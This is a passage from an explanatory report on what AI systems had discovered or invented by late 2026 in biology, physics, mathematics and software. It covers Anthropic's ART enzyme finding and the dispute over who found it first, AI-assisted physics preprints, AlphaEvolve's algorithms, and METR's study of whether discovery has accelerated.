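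Unlike the Navier–Stokes proof, the manuscripts also raise the question of whether the model chose its own problems. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, but several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself. Those questions are very specialised or go against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubt that anyone at the company would have thought of them. If they are right, the model did a part of research that Buzzard thought machines were abysmal at. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked.

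## What has AI discovered in physics and the laboratory sciences?

The clearest AI breakthrough outside mathematics is still AlphaFold, a purpose-built tool whose success is due mainly to the people who made it. General-purpose models have since found an uncharacterised genetic structure in viruses, suggested drugs for people to test and carried out very long calculations in theoretical physics. Some of this work needed little human help. But nobody has yet shown that any of it is as important as the unit distance disproof, and in biology the experiments that could show this have barely begun.

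### AlphaFold as an instrument

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. In a 2020 test on proteins whose shapes were not yet public, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

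People chose the problem for AlphaFold, designed the network and trained it on a narrow, specialised collection of data that researchers had built up over decades. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes much of AlphaFold's strength to that data. AlphaFold does not choose questions or decide what its answers mean, so it made sense for the Nobel Prize to go to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind.

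Biologists now use AlphaFold as a research tool. They usually look for new enzymes for CRISPR, a bacterial defence system adapted for gene editing, by searching databases for sequences similar to those of known ones. Jennifer Doudna, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing, and her colleagues combined AlphaFold2's predicted structures with older computational tools and found previously unknown Cas13 enzymes, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute. Her team has also used AI to design a new version of TnpB, a tiny enzyme that cuts DNA, according to Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena*. In both projects, the researchers knew what they were looking for and used AI to find or design it.

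### Ideas for people to test

Google's AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, had its best-known success in early 2025 with the puzzle about bacteria that Demski's readers discussed. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria in virus-like shells. A shell needs a tail to get its DNA into a cell, and each tail fits only certain bacteria, so the puzzle was why the same pieces of DNA turn up in many species. The team had found, but not yet published, that the shells pick up tails from viruses that infect different species. Given a short description of the puzzle, the co-scientist ranked this explanation first among its hypotheses after two days.

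Checking it took no time because the team had already done the experiments. But a 2023 paper that the co-scientist had been given reported that the shells take their tails from viruses. The co-scientist only had to infer that they could use a wider range of viruses than the paper suggested. Penadés told New Scientist that all the pieces had already been published, but in different places. Patel found the ability to connect such pieces missing in 2023, so the case is good evidence of what such a system can do. It is not a discovery by AI, because people had already made it.

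In May 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, announced a candidate drug for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss in older people. The researchers chose the disease. Their system, Robin, read the literature, proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do so. People tested those drugs on cells in a dish. Robin then analysed the data and suggested a second round of tests, which identified ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

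The AI system produced the idea and the analysis, so this is close to a direct result. It is a small one so far, because researchers had already studied drugs of the same type for other eye diseases, and clearing more debris in a dish does not mean a patient will see better.

In 2026, an automated yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden worked on a larger scale. It handled about 60,000 recorded relationships and 1,933 hypotheses, though people still did some of the physical work. Kitano has long wanted machines to explore hypotheses in such numbers, but the count is a poor measure of progress until some of the hypotheses prove to matter to other biologists.

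OpenAI's study of genes in the mouse brain is also at an early stage, because it offers leads for experiments that are still far from a treatment.

### A strange repeat in viral DNA

Anthropic's September 2026 discovery of a novel enzyme system is the best candidate for a direct result in biology. The company had set up a biology research group with its own laboratory that spring. Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists", according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

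The scientists asked for interesting, uncharacterised examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. (Cells usually copy in the other direction.) Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, describes how about 950 agents narrowed the search:

1. They examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases from public databases.
2. They reduced these to about 3,500 candidate systems, and then to the 20 that looked most promising.
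3. They wrote a detailed report on each of the 20.
4. One agent, while reading the raw DNA around a gene, noticed a sequence that kept repeating. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature to see whether anybody had described them.

The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human intervention, according to preprint figures cited in Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026). Anthropic thinks an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for this kind of analysis.

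In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a genetic system in "jumbo" phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. They call it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene of unknown function, and a row of repeated DNA sequences, each about 200 letters long.

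Biologists care about the repeats because CRISPR has a similar row of them. Bacteria copy the CRISPR row into short RNAs, and each RNA guides a cutting enzyme to DNA that matches it. Changing the RNA sends the enzyme to different DNA, which makes CRISPR useful for editing genes. If ART's repeats direct its reverse transcriptase in a comparable way, people might be able to reprogram that enzyme too.

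Anthropic's scientists have run two early tests, which Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes. They re-examined data from a 2022 experiment on bacteria infected with a phage called SA1, and found many small RNA molecules that came from the repeats. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and saw small RNAs there too. They have not shown that the reverse transcriptase works, that it uses these RNAs, or that ART edits anything.

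Part of the system was also known already. A 2021 paper on a phage called MarsHill had identified the enzyme and proposed an associated RNA, but did not describe the repeats or the partner gene. Anthropic acknowledged this when it announced the result (The Indian Express, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*).

So the new part was noticing the repeats and connecting the three pieces. According to Infobae, Yoon and colleagues also tested how easily models can do that by giving seven of Anthropic's models the same sequences and asking for a description of the system. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models spotted the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the DNA was in files and the models had a set of analysis tools, the rate fell as low as 32% for one of them. In 39% of those attempts, the model never read a long enough stretch of DNA to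 see more than one repeat.

This suggests that the agent succeeded because it looked at the raw data. Standard search programs sort sequences by features that people chose in advance, so they can miss oddities that those features don't capture. People can spot such oddities, but nobody can read through a billion protein clusters. An agent that reads DNA without relying much on preset features is therefore useful, even if the pattern was easy to see once somebody looked.

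### Mestre's four years

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen objected that his group already knew about the system. He says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which relays reporting by The New York Times. The group had used the same 2022 data in which Anthropic found its small RNAs. The group's findings were not public, but Mestre had used Claude constantly for three years and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes.

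The Irish Times raised the central question in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre told CNN that information about his work might have reached the model through training, or that the search might have involved much more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He considers the second explanation more plausible and says he cannot show that Anthropic deliberately took anything.

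Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Outsiders cannot check the last two statements.

The experiment with seven models is some evidence against a leak. If capable models can see the repeats when given the DNA, Claude did not need Mestre's drafts to notice them. But the experiment does not explain why the agents put this family among their top 20, and a hint from training could have helped with that choice. The shared data set is weaker evidence of copying than it sounds, because anyone checking whether a phage produces certain RNAs would look for published data on infected bacteria. Anthropic could rerun the search with a model from a developer to which Mestre never gave his drafts. If that model also found ART, the suspicion of a leak would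 largely disappear.

Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, partly supports Mestre's second explanation. He points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and that the lead author, Peter Yoon, used to work in Doudna's laboratory. People with that background know that reverse transcriptases are a good place to look for surprises. In bacteria, genes for these enzymes often sit beside a partner gene and RNAs that work with them, so asking for unusual examples was already a well-informed request.

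But choosing where to look is part of setting the task. If Anthropic's account is complete, nobody told the agent to look for repeats or pointed it to this phage, and its own choice of where to look led directly to the discovery of the pattern. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London calls it "a real shift" for an agent to judge for itself what is interesting in the data, rather than being asked to analyse a particular data set. People did the laboratory work, as Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* emphasises, but so far that work has mostly been checking.

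Mestre's priority matters for who deserves credit, but it bears on Claude's ability only if the model had access to his work. It seems that several groups could have made the discovery. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers posted a report of similar arrays beside a different family of enzymes, which it had found using a model trained only on DNA.

ART is a good lead but not a breakthrough, at least not yet. Dario Amodei suggested that it could be a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the announcement. Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the arrays "genuinely intriguing" and worth further study. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota found the results very interesting but preliminary, because they do not demonstrate gene editing or show what the system does.

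### Long calculations in theoretical physics

As in mathematics, people can check many results in theoretical physics without an experiment. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes one such result from February. Peter Woit, a Columbia mathematician and well-known critic of speculative physics, covers two others on his blog, a September calculation (*Some HEP-TH News*, 2026) and an October preprint (*AI and Chiral Fermions*, 2026).

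| Problem | What people did | What the models did | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula for certain interactions between gluons, the particles that carry the strong force | Chose a problem that had defeated them; wrote the paper | GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the answer; an internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours | The physicists checked the calculations by hand |
| A six-particle scattering amplitude at "nine loops" | Gave a short prompt and told Claude to keep going | Claude named the problem it was most likely to manage, then did the calculation | Lance Dixon, a specialist, validated the result |
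| Putting certain particles on a lattice | Nathaniel Craig proposed a strategy and revised it with outside experts | GPT-6 Astra led the proof and ran the tests | Tests that Craig and his colleagues proposed, including some in Lean |

Physicists use quantities called amplitudes to calculate how likely a particle interaction is. They usually compute an amplitude as a series of corrections called loops, each much harder to compute than the last. The physicist Matt von Hippel publicly challenged AI companies to reach nine loops in a particular theory, using only the computing power an academic could get. Anthropic used $1,000 to $2,000 worth of Claude's time on the challenge.

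Claude had a say in the choice of problem, and one of the human messages told it to keep working while its user slept. But Woit's impression is that Claude applied known methods on a huge scale and did not invent a new one. The theory is also a simplified relative of the one that describes the strong force, so the answer does not predict the outcome of any real collision. Physicists hope that such calculations will reveal a deeper structure, but Woit does not know whether this one helps.

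Humans and AI divided the work less completely for the gluon result. Andrew Strominger of Harvard and three other physicists worked with the models as collaborators, and Strominger chose a problem that the physicists understood well enough to state clearly. Alex Lupsasca, one of the four, who also works for OpenAI, called it "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI". The model's reasoning impressed Strominger, who said the physicists might have found the trick themselves the next day or never. He expected the finding to interest mainly specialists.

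Craig's problem is the most important of the three. Physicists often replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, called a lattice, to define a theory exactly and calculate with a computer. This has worked well for electromagnetism and the strong force. But the electroweak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and for about fifty years nobody has had a fully satisfactory way to put such particles on a lattice. Martin Lüscher worked out a simpler case in 1998. Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI for a year, claims to extend Lüscher's method to some harder cases, including the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces.

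If specialists confirm Craig's 123-page preprint and find the method useful, it could qualify as a breakthrough. It would be a team result, because Craig supplied the strategy and revised it over several rounds with Astra, which he calls "essential", and with outside experts.

### The quantum gravity preprint

The most ambitious claim in physics came on 25 November, when Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works for OpenAI, posted a preprint on quantum gravity. General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, while quantum mechanics describes the other forces. When physicists treat gravity as small quantum ripples on a fixed background, their calculations produce infinities that the usual techniques cannot remove. String theory and loop quantum gravity are two attempts to solve this problem, but neither is complete.

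Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, proposes a different route, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Take two events, one after the other. Light leaving the first spreads out in a cone, and light converging on the second forms another. The region enclosed by the two cones is a causal diamond, and the cones meet at a surface called its corner.
2. Einstein's equations restrict what can happen on the cones. Solve those restrictions first, using ordinary classical physics. This leaves only the quantities that one can choose freely, such as the gravitational waves on each cone and the position and orientation of the corner.
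3. Turn these quantities into quantum operators by the standard rule, which replaces a classical relation between each pair of quantities with a quantum one.
4. Measure time from inside the region, since there is no fixed background to provide a clock. The reading is the distance along a light ray, in suitable units, from a small surface near the first event to the corner. Gravitational waves change this reading.
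5. Build larger regions by joining diamonds together. At each join, add up the contributions of all possible states of the shared boundary.

Chandrasekaran claims that each sum in the last step is finite. As a check, he calculates the amplitude for a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, to appear and disappear. The full answer is finite, although it becomes infinite if one first expands it in powers of *G*, the strength of gravity.

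A simple integral, not the one in the paper, shows how that can happen. Integrating 1/((1 + *k*)(1 + *Gk*)) from *k* = 0 to infinity gives log(1/*G*)/(1 − *G*), which is about 4.65 when *G* = 0.01. If the integrand is first expanded in powers of *G*, the leading term is 1/(1 + *k*), and its integral is infinite. The infinity comes from the expansion, not from the original integral. Many physicists have hoped that the infinities of quantum gravity arise in the same way.

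He also claims that a diamond of limited size has only a finite number of independent quantum states. He uses the theory to derive the Bekenstein–Hawking formula, in which a black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon, and a known correction to it. He recovers Einstein's equations with their first quantum corrections at large scales.

He says "several" of the calculations and proofs came from many months of collaboration with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. OpenAI provided the computing power. The paper does not identify which parts came from the model. In October he had described how he divides the work in another project, on what happens to information that falls into a black hole. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that he chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges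 which answers matter, while agents calculate, explore alternatives and review arguments. If he worked the same way here, this is clearly a team effort.

### What Oppenheim, Woit and others made of it

Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London wrote that the paper does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. He had also asked Claude to review it, and the model listed more than ten problems. That list needs checking as much as a model's proof would. Oppenheim is an expert, but he defends a rival theory, as Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out.

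*ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) summarises a critic's technical objections, which carry more weight because other physicists can examine them. In general relativity, the laws must not depend on the choice of coordinates. The critic argues that Chandrasekaran assumes his quantum theory has this property without proving that a consistent theory satisfying all his assumptions exists. The critic also doubts that solving the restrictions before quantising leads to a unique quantum theory. If these objections are right, finite sums would not be enough, because they might not belong to a theory of gravity.

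The paper is also limited to gravity in empty space. Xataka adds that the existence of states inside the diamond depends on a step described in a footnote as heuristic, and that the theory currently offers nothing to measure.

Woit dismissed it as "worthless slop" in the comments under his post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (Woit, 2026). He said he had seen thousands of papers making similar claims about quantum gravity, none of which had worked out, and that OpenAI had a record of misleading claims about physics. He gave no technical reasons. One of his readers objected that the introduction explains its ideas clearly. Woit's argument is a sensible way to decide what to read, but weak evidence that this paper is wrong.

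The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was kinder. He thought the paper contained work that would once have taken years, and that without AI it would have attracted less excitement and milder criticism. That seems about right. The preprint's construction, proposed by a physicist and a model, reproduces several results that physicists trust. But nobody has ever measured the entropy of a black hole, so these checks only compare one theory with another, and the proposal remains unconfirmed.

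### Why proof takes longer

A proof settles a question in mathematics, but in physics even a perfect proof shows only what follows from the assumptions, as Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) argues. General relativity accounted for a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about, but physicists also wanted to test a prediction made in advance. They did so in 1919, when observers measured how the Sun bends starlight during an eclipse, and later teams confirmed the result with better instruments. Physicists have several candidate theories of quantum gravity but no experiment that could distinguish between them, so they would be unable to test another candidate against the rest, however good it was.

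Lean does not remove this problem, because physicists still have to judge whether a mathematical object resembles anything in nature. OpenAI described part of its October work on particle theory as "a unified completion of the Standard Model". Woit objects that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass.

In biology, the delay comes from experiments. Japanese researchers noticed the odd row of repeats now called CRISPR in 1987. Biologists did not show until 2007 that the repeats belong to a bacterial defence system, and they turned that system into a programmable tool in 2012. The first treatment based on it was approved in 2023. Research on ART is at about the stage CRISPR research had reached in 1987, though biologists now have much better tools.

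Faster thinking shortens only part of a research project. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, and each round takes three months in the laboratory and one month of analysis and planning. The project would take 40 months, or 30 if an AI system did all the thinking instantly. To finish much sooner, the system would have to choose experiments well enough to need fewer rounds, or run many experiments at once. If it needed only five rounds, the project would take 15 months. Better judgement about what to test may therefore save more time than faster analysis.

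Robots could also speed up laboratory work, though even a perfect robot would have to wait for cells to grow. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that biology will need robots able to do the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct, and that "we aren't really close". Anthropic is investing in hardware that would let agents operate physical devices safely.

The delay is longest for drugs because they have to be tested in people. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit, and phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has taken longer to test than to design. The company used AI both to find the target protein and to design the molecule. It had a candidate within about 18 months, in early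 2021, but didn't publish phase 2 results until June 2025. In that trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by about 20 millilitres with a placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to establish that the drug works.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has gone further, and its maker Takeda reported successful phase 3 trials in December 2025. It counts as an AI-originated drug only if the term is used loosely, because its designers relied heavily on simulations of how molecules bind to proteins, and machine learning was one of several tools. For both drugs, people ran the programme and used specialised software. If a general-purpose agent proposed a good new drug in 2026, a phase 3 result would probably not come until the 2030s.

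The date of an AI breakthrough in biology may therefore be clear only in hindsight. If ART turns out to be a programmable tool for writing DNA, people will probably date the discovery to September 2026, even though only a row of repeats had been found by then and people disagreed about who saw it first.

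## What has AI invented in software and algorithms?

AI systems have invented algorithms that save Google a measurable share of its computing power, and they hold a few records for efficient code. Most of these are small improvements to things people had already built, and by August 2026 they had not visibly sped up algorithmic progress overall. But the number of reported software security flaws has risen steeply.

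### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-documented system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Like its predecessor FunSearch, it improves programs by variation and selection. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes roughly the following loop.

1. A person writes a program that solves the problem, however badly, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The person also supplies a test, which is a second program that scores any solution.
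2. AlphaEvolve picks a promising program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with earlier attempts and their scores.
3. A Gemini model proposes a change to the code.
4. The test runs the changed program and scores it. The user can put easy tests before expensive ones, so that bad programs drop out early.
5. AlphaEvolve adds the scored program to the database, and the best programs become the starting points for further changes.

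AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code and needs only thousands of outputs from a model, whereas FunSearch could change 10 to 20 lines and needed millions. The model can make any number of bad suggestions because the test rejects them. But this works only for problems whose solutions can be scored automatically, so Novikov and colleagues rule out anything that needs experiments done by hand.

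### What it has improved

One of AlphaEvolve's inventions is a short formula that decides which machine in a Google data centre should run a job. Machines often run out of memory while they still have processor time to spare, or the reverse, and the leftover capacity goes to waste. If a job would take a share *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a share *m* of its free memory, the formula gives that machine the score

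−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the formula favours machines where the job would use the same share of processor and memory. If the job would take 20% of each on one machine, and 40% of the processor and 10% of the memory on another, the machines score −2.4 and −4.75, and the job goes to the first. Google found that the formula recovers 0.7% of its computing resources worldwide.

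AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that performs a basic operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices, which are large tables of numbers. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing the matrices into pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut the total training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The overall saving was much smaller because the kernel accounts for only about a twentieth of the training time.

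AlphaEvolve's other results also need careful interpretation. It sped up by 32% another important kernel, used in the part of a model called attention. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, but Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary design software found the same saving at a later stage. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%, often by a very small margin.

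AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. The school method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve's method needs 48 and works when the entries are complex numbers. It was the first improvement for that case in 56 years.

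Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists what the system had done a year later. Google now uses it regularly in chip design. In two days, it found better rules for managing a cache (fast temporary storage), a task that had previously taken people months. It cut a DNA-sequencing tool's errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%, and the delivery company FM Logistic used it to make its routes 10.4% more efficient. These figures come from Google and its customers, who had no reason to publicise failures. The method does not depend on Google, though. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

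### What people supply

People choose the problem and write the test, and the test can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Terence Tao and Javier Gómez Serrano suggested most of the mathematical problems and advised on how to formulate them.

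An AlphaEvolve invention is a direct result if a person writes the test once and leaves the system to run, and a team result if experts steer the work by rewriting the test after seeing the output. AlphaEvolve's inventions probably include both kinds. But the case for calling any of them a breakthrough is weak, because their value lies mostly in savings to Google or slight numerical improvements.

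### Counting all discoveries

A list of successes cannot show whether a field is moving faster, because people might have made the same discoveries just as soon without AI. So, for the METR study mentioned earlier, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush counted discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI with them. They plotted public records over time and looked for a change of slope around January 2026, when they thought the effects of AI might become visible. This method includes work by people who used AI without mentioning it, but it cannot show that AI caused a change.

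The clearest change was in software security vulnerabilities. The last column below compares the yearly rate in 2026 with the total for 2025.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Change in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | About 8 times |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | About 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | About 2.8 times |
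| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | About 2.5 times |

AI probably caused much of the increase for cURL and OpenSSL, where most of the extra reports have some link to it. For Microsoft, only 1.3% of the reports mention AI. The danger has not necessarily grown as fast as the number of reports. Of the 15 cURL flaws linked to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating. The security company VulnCheck found that the number of reported flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number known to have been used in attacks grew by only 10%. Attacks can come months or years after a report, so that gap may narrow.

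The evidence for a probable acceleration in mathematics is weaker. Mathematicians had been solving just under two problems a year from Ben Green's list of 100, and then AI systems and people between them settled two and a half more in about eight months. Progress on a list of 78 problems in computational geometry showed no acceleration. Monthly combinatorics submissions to arXiv, the main server for preprints, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. The study appeared on 14 August, before the Navier–Stokes announcement.

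For algorithms, Cunningham and Rush collected seven series, none of which shows a clear acceleration.

| Series | What counts as progress | Recent record |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Less time to train a small language model | Regular gains since September 2025; five credited to AI |
| CIFAR-10 | Less time to train an image classifier | An AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23% |
| Stockfish | A stronger chess program on the same hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 |
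| Gurobi | Faster software for planning and scheduling problems | 13.1% in 2024, 0.6% in 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Better answers to a public set of such problems | Steady, with the busiest period around 2020 |
| Hutter Prize | Smaller compressed copy of a sample of Wikipedia | No change since October 2023 |
| Matrix multiplication | Lower exponent (explained below) | Last lowered in 2024 |

Several of these series could hardly have shown an acceleration by August. Gurobi publishes one release a year, and the latest in the series is from 2025. The Hutter Prize and the matrix exponent often go years without a new record, so eight months without one mean little. The finding therefore rests mainly on nanoGPT, CIFAR-10, Stockfish and perhaps MIPLIB.

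The matrix exponent also shows how an AI system can break a famous record without advancing the field. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes roughly *n*^ω operations, where ω is the exponent, and mathematicians try to prove that ω is as small as possible. A method for 4 × 4 matrices also works on larger ones, because one can treat blocks of numbers as single entries. If the method uses *k* multiplications, it gives an exponent of log *k*/log 4. Strassen's 49 multiplications give 2.807, and AlphaEvolve's 48 give 2.792. But people had already reached 2.3755 by 1990, using different methods, and the record is now 2.371339. AlphaEvolve would have needed a method with far fewer than 48 multiplications to beat it.

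### The nanoGPT record

In the nanoGPT contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. AI companies do similar work on a much larger scale. The contest produced Muon, an optimizer (a method for adjusting a model during training) that was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

METR (2026) and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* give enough dates to calculate how fast the record fell.

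| Period | Record at the end | Average fall per month |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 3 minutes, from 45 | 29% |
| January to July 2025 | About 3 minutes | About 0 |
| July to October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 7% |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds | 9% |

The rapid fall in 2024 came mostly from people applying techniques that already existed elsewhere. Since mid-2025 the record has fallen by 7 to 9% a month. If AI had doubled that pace, the record would be falling by about 15% a month. "No acceleration" therefore means that progress continues without speeding up, and AI may still be contributing to it. However, some people may have used AI since late 2025 without saying so, in which case part of the effect came before the January breakpoint.

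The first four records credited to AI systems were real improvements, but METR rated none of them as a deep idea. One system, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, an error people had missed for months. Most of the recent human contributions were no deeper. A person shared the credit for each of the four AI records, so they are weak evidence of what AI can do alone.

In July, METR (2026) tested that by letting agents work on the contest code for up to five days, at a cost of up to $10,000 per run. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two better models' ideas and called one of GPT-5.5's the "coolest" of the batch, but described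 the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

For comparison, METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500, for each 1% improvement. At that rate, $10,000 would buy a 4% improvement. The estimate relies heavily on interviews with two contributors and leaves out much of the time people spend thinking about the problem. If the true human cost were $10,000 per 1%, Opus 4.8 would have been slightly cheaper than a person.

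METR compares this kind of research to picking apples. Agents easily pick the fruit they can reach and then slow down, while people carry on to the higher branches. If that is right, a new model should produce a burst of small records on many problems, after which progress returns to its old pace. This would explain why Yuksekgonul and colleagues beat the record on all five problems they tried, yet no lasting acceleration followed. It would also mean that progress speeds up only if new models keep finding improvements that earlier models could not.

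One nanoGPT contest counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps in May, against a human baseline of 2,990, after the company's agents had made about 10,000 training runs. Prime Intellect's later comparison of 18 models, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, reports that Claude Fable 5 needed 2,726 steps. Fewer steps do not always mean less time, because each step may take longer.

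### Spending, difficulty, secrecy or bad data?

METR offers four possible reasons why AI has sped up some kinds of discovery more than others, and one is the difference in spending. Anthropic alone has promised up to $100 million in model use for finding and fixing security flaws, and nobody has announced anything comparable for chess programs. But METR's July experiment suggests that money alone would probably not be enough. The newer models gained roughly the same small amount each time their spending doubled, so ten times the budget would add only a little over three such gains.

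Difficulty seems to explain more. A new security flaw counts however easy it was to find, whereas a new algorithm counts only if it beats everything people have tried. A large program can contain many flaws that nobody has looked for, but experts have worked on Stockfish for over a decade. So the seven algorithm series would look flatter than the vulnerability counts even if AI were equally good at both kinds of work.

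Secrecy almost certainly hides some progress. Google had been using AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula for over a year before it announced the system. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol ran a training process that made its models generate text over 15% more efficiently. Anthropic has limited how much Fable 5 will help the public develop frontier language models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which people invented, although it would also fit with hidden discoveries. Secrecy cannot explain why progress in public contests has not accelerated, because anyone can enter them with a public model.

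METR's data may also contain errors, because agents collected and analysed all of it. Cunningham and Rush audited the results and warn that mistakes probably remain. A few errors would not explain the difference between 9 and 36 cURL flaws, and readers can check such a count against the project's own list. The dates of Erdős solutions are much less reliable, because METR had to guess them from the years of the papers cited on Bloom's website, against his advice. METR hoped to examine the four explanations in a follow-up, but its *Notes* had listed no follow-up by 16 November.

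### Papers, theorems and software releases

If AI were speeding up science as a whole, researchers should be producing more or better work. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked for signs of this in about 70,000 arXiv papers and in the server's records for the past 20 years. The number of AI papers had more than quadrupled in recent years, but most other fields had sped up only slightly. Established authors had appeared on more papers since late 2022, mainly because teams had grown. Their output was almost flat when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors.

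The papers did not contain more theorems either. Brand also had GPT-5.4 check 4,800 proofs, reasoning that authors who used AI to review their work would make fewer of the mistakes AI can catch. If anything, the error rate rose in 2025. This suggests that many authors were not using AI to check their proofs, although GPT-5.4 may have misjudged some proofs.

Brand suggests that better tools have not yet produced more science because researchers have limited attention and still need to understand what a model has done, experiments take time, and heavy use of the best models is expensive. Software shows a similar pattern. Brand cites Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI led people to write more than ten times as many lines of code but had a much smaller effect on how often they released software.

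Brand's evidence is mostly from 2025 or earlier, before the results that started the current argument. The number of combinatorics papers doubled afterwards, between January and July 2026. Checking the proofs in those papers as Brand did would help show whether mathematicians are now producing more results that are sound or just more text.

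## Why might a team with a model succeed before a model alone?

A research project can fail at any step, and a skilled person can often rescue it at the steps where models are weak. In laboratory science, this is a good reason to expect a team with a model to succeed before a model alone, because checking is slow and much of what scientists know is unwritten. The reason is weaker in mathematics, where a program can check a proof and a company can run thousands of attempts without supervision.

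### Three premises and an invented example

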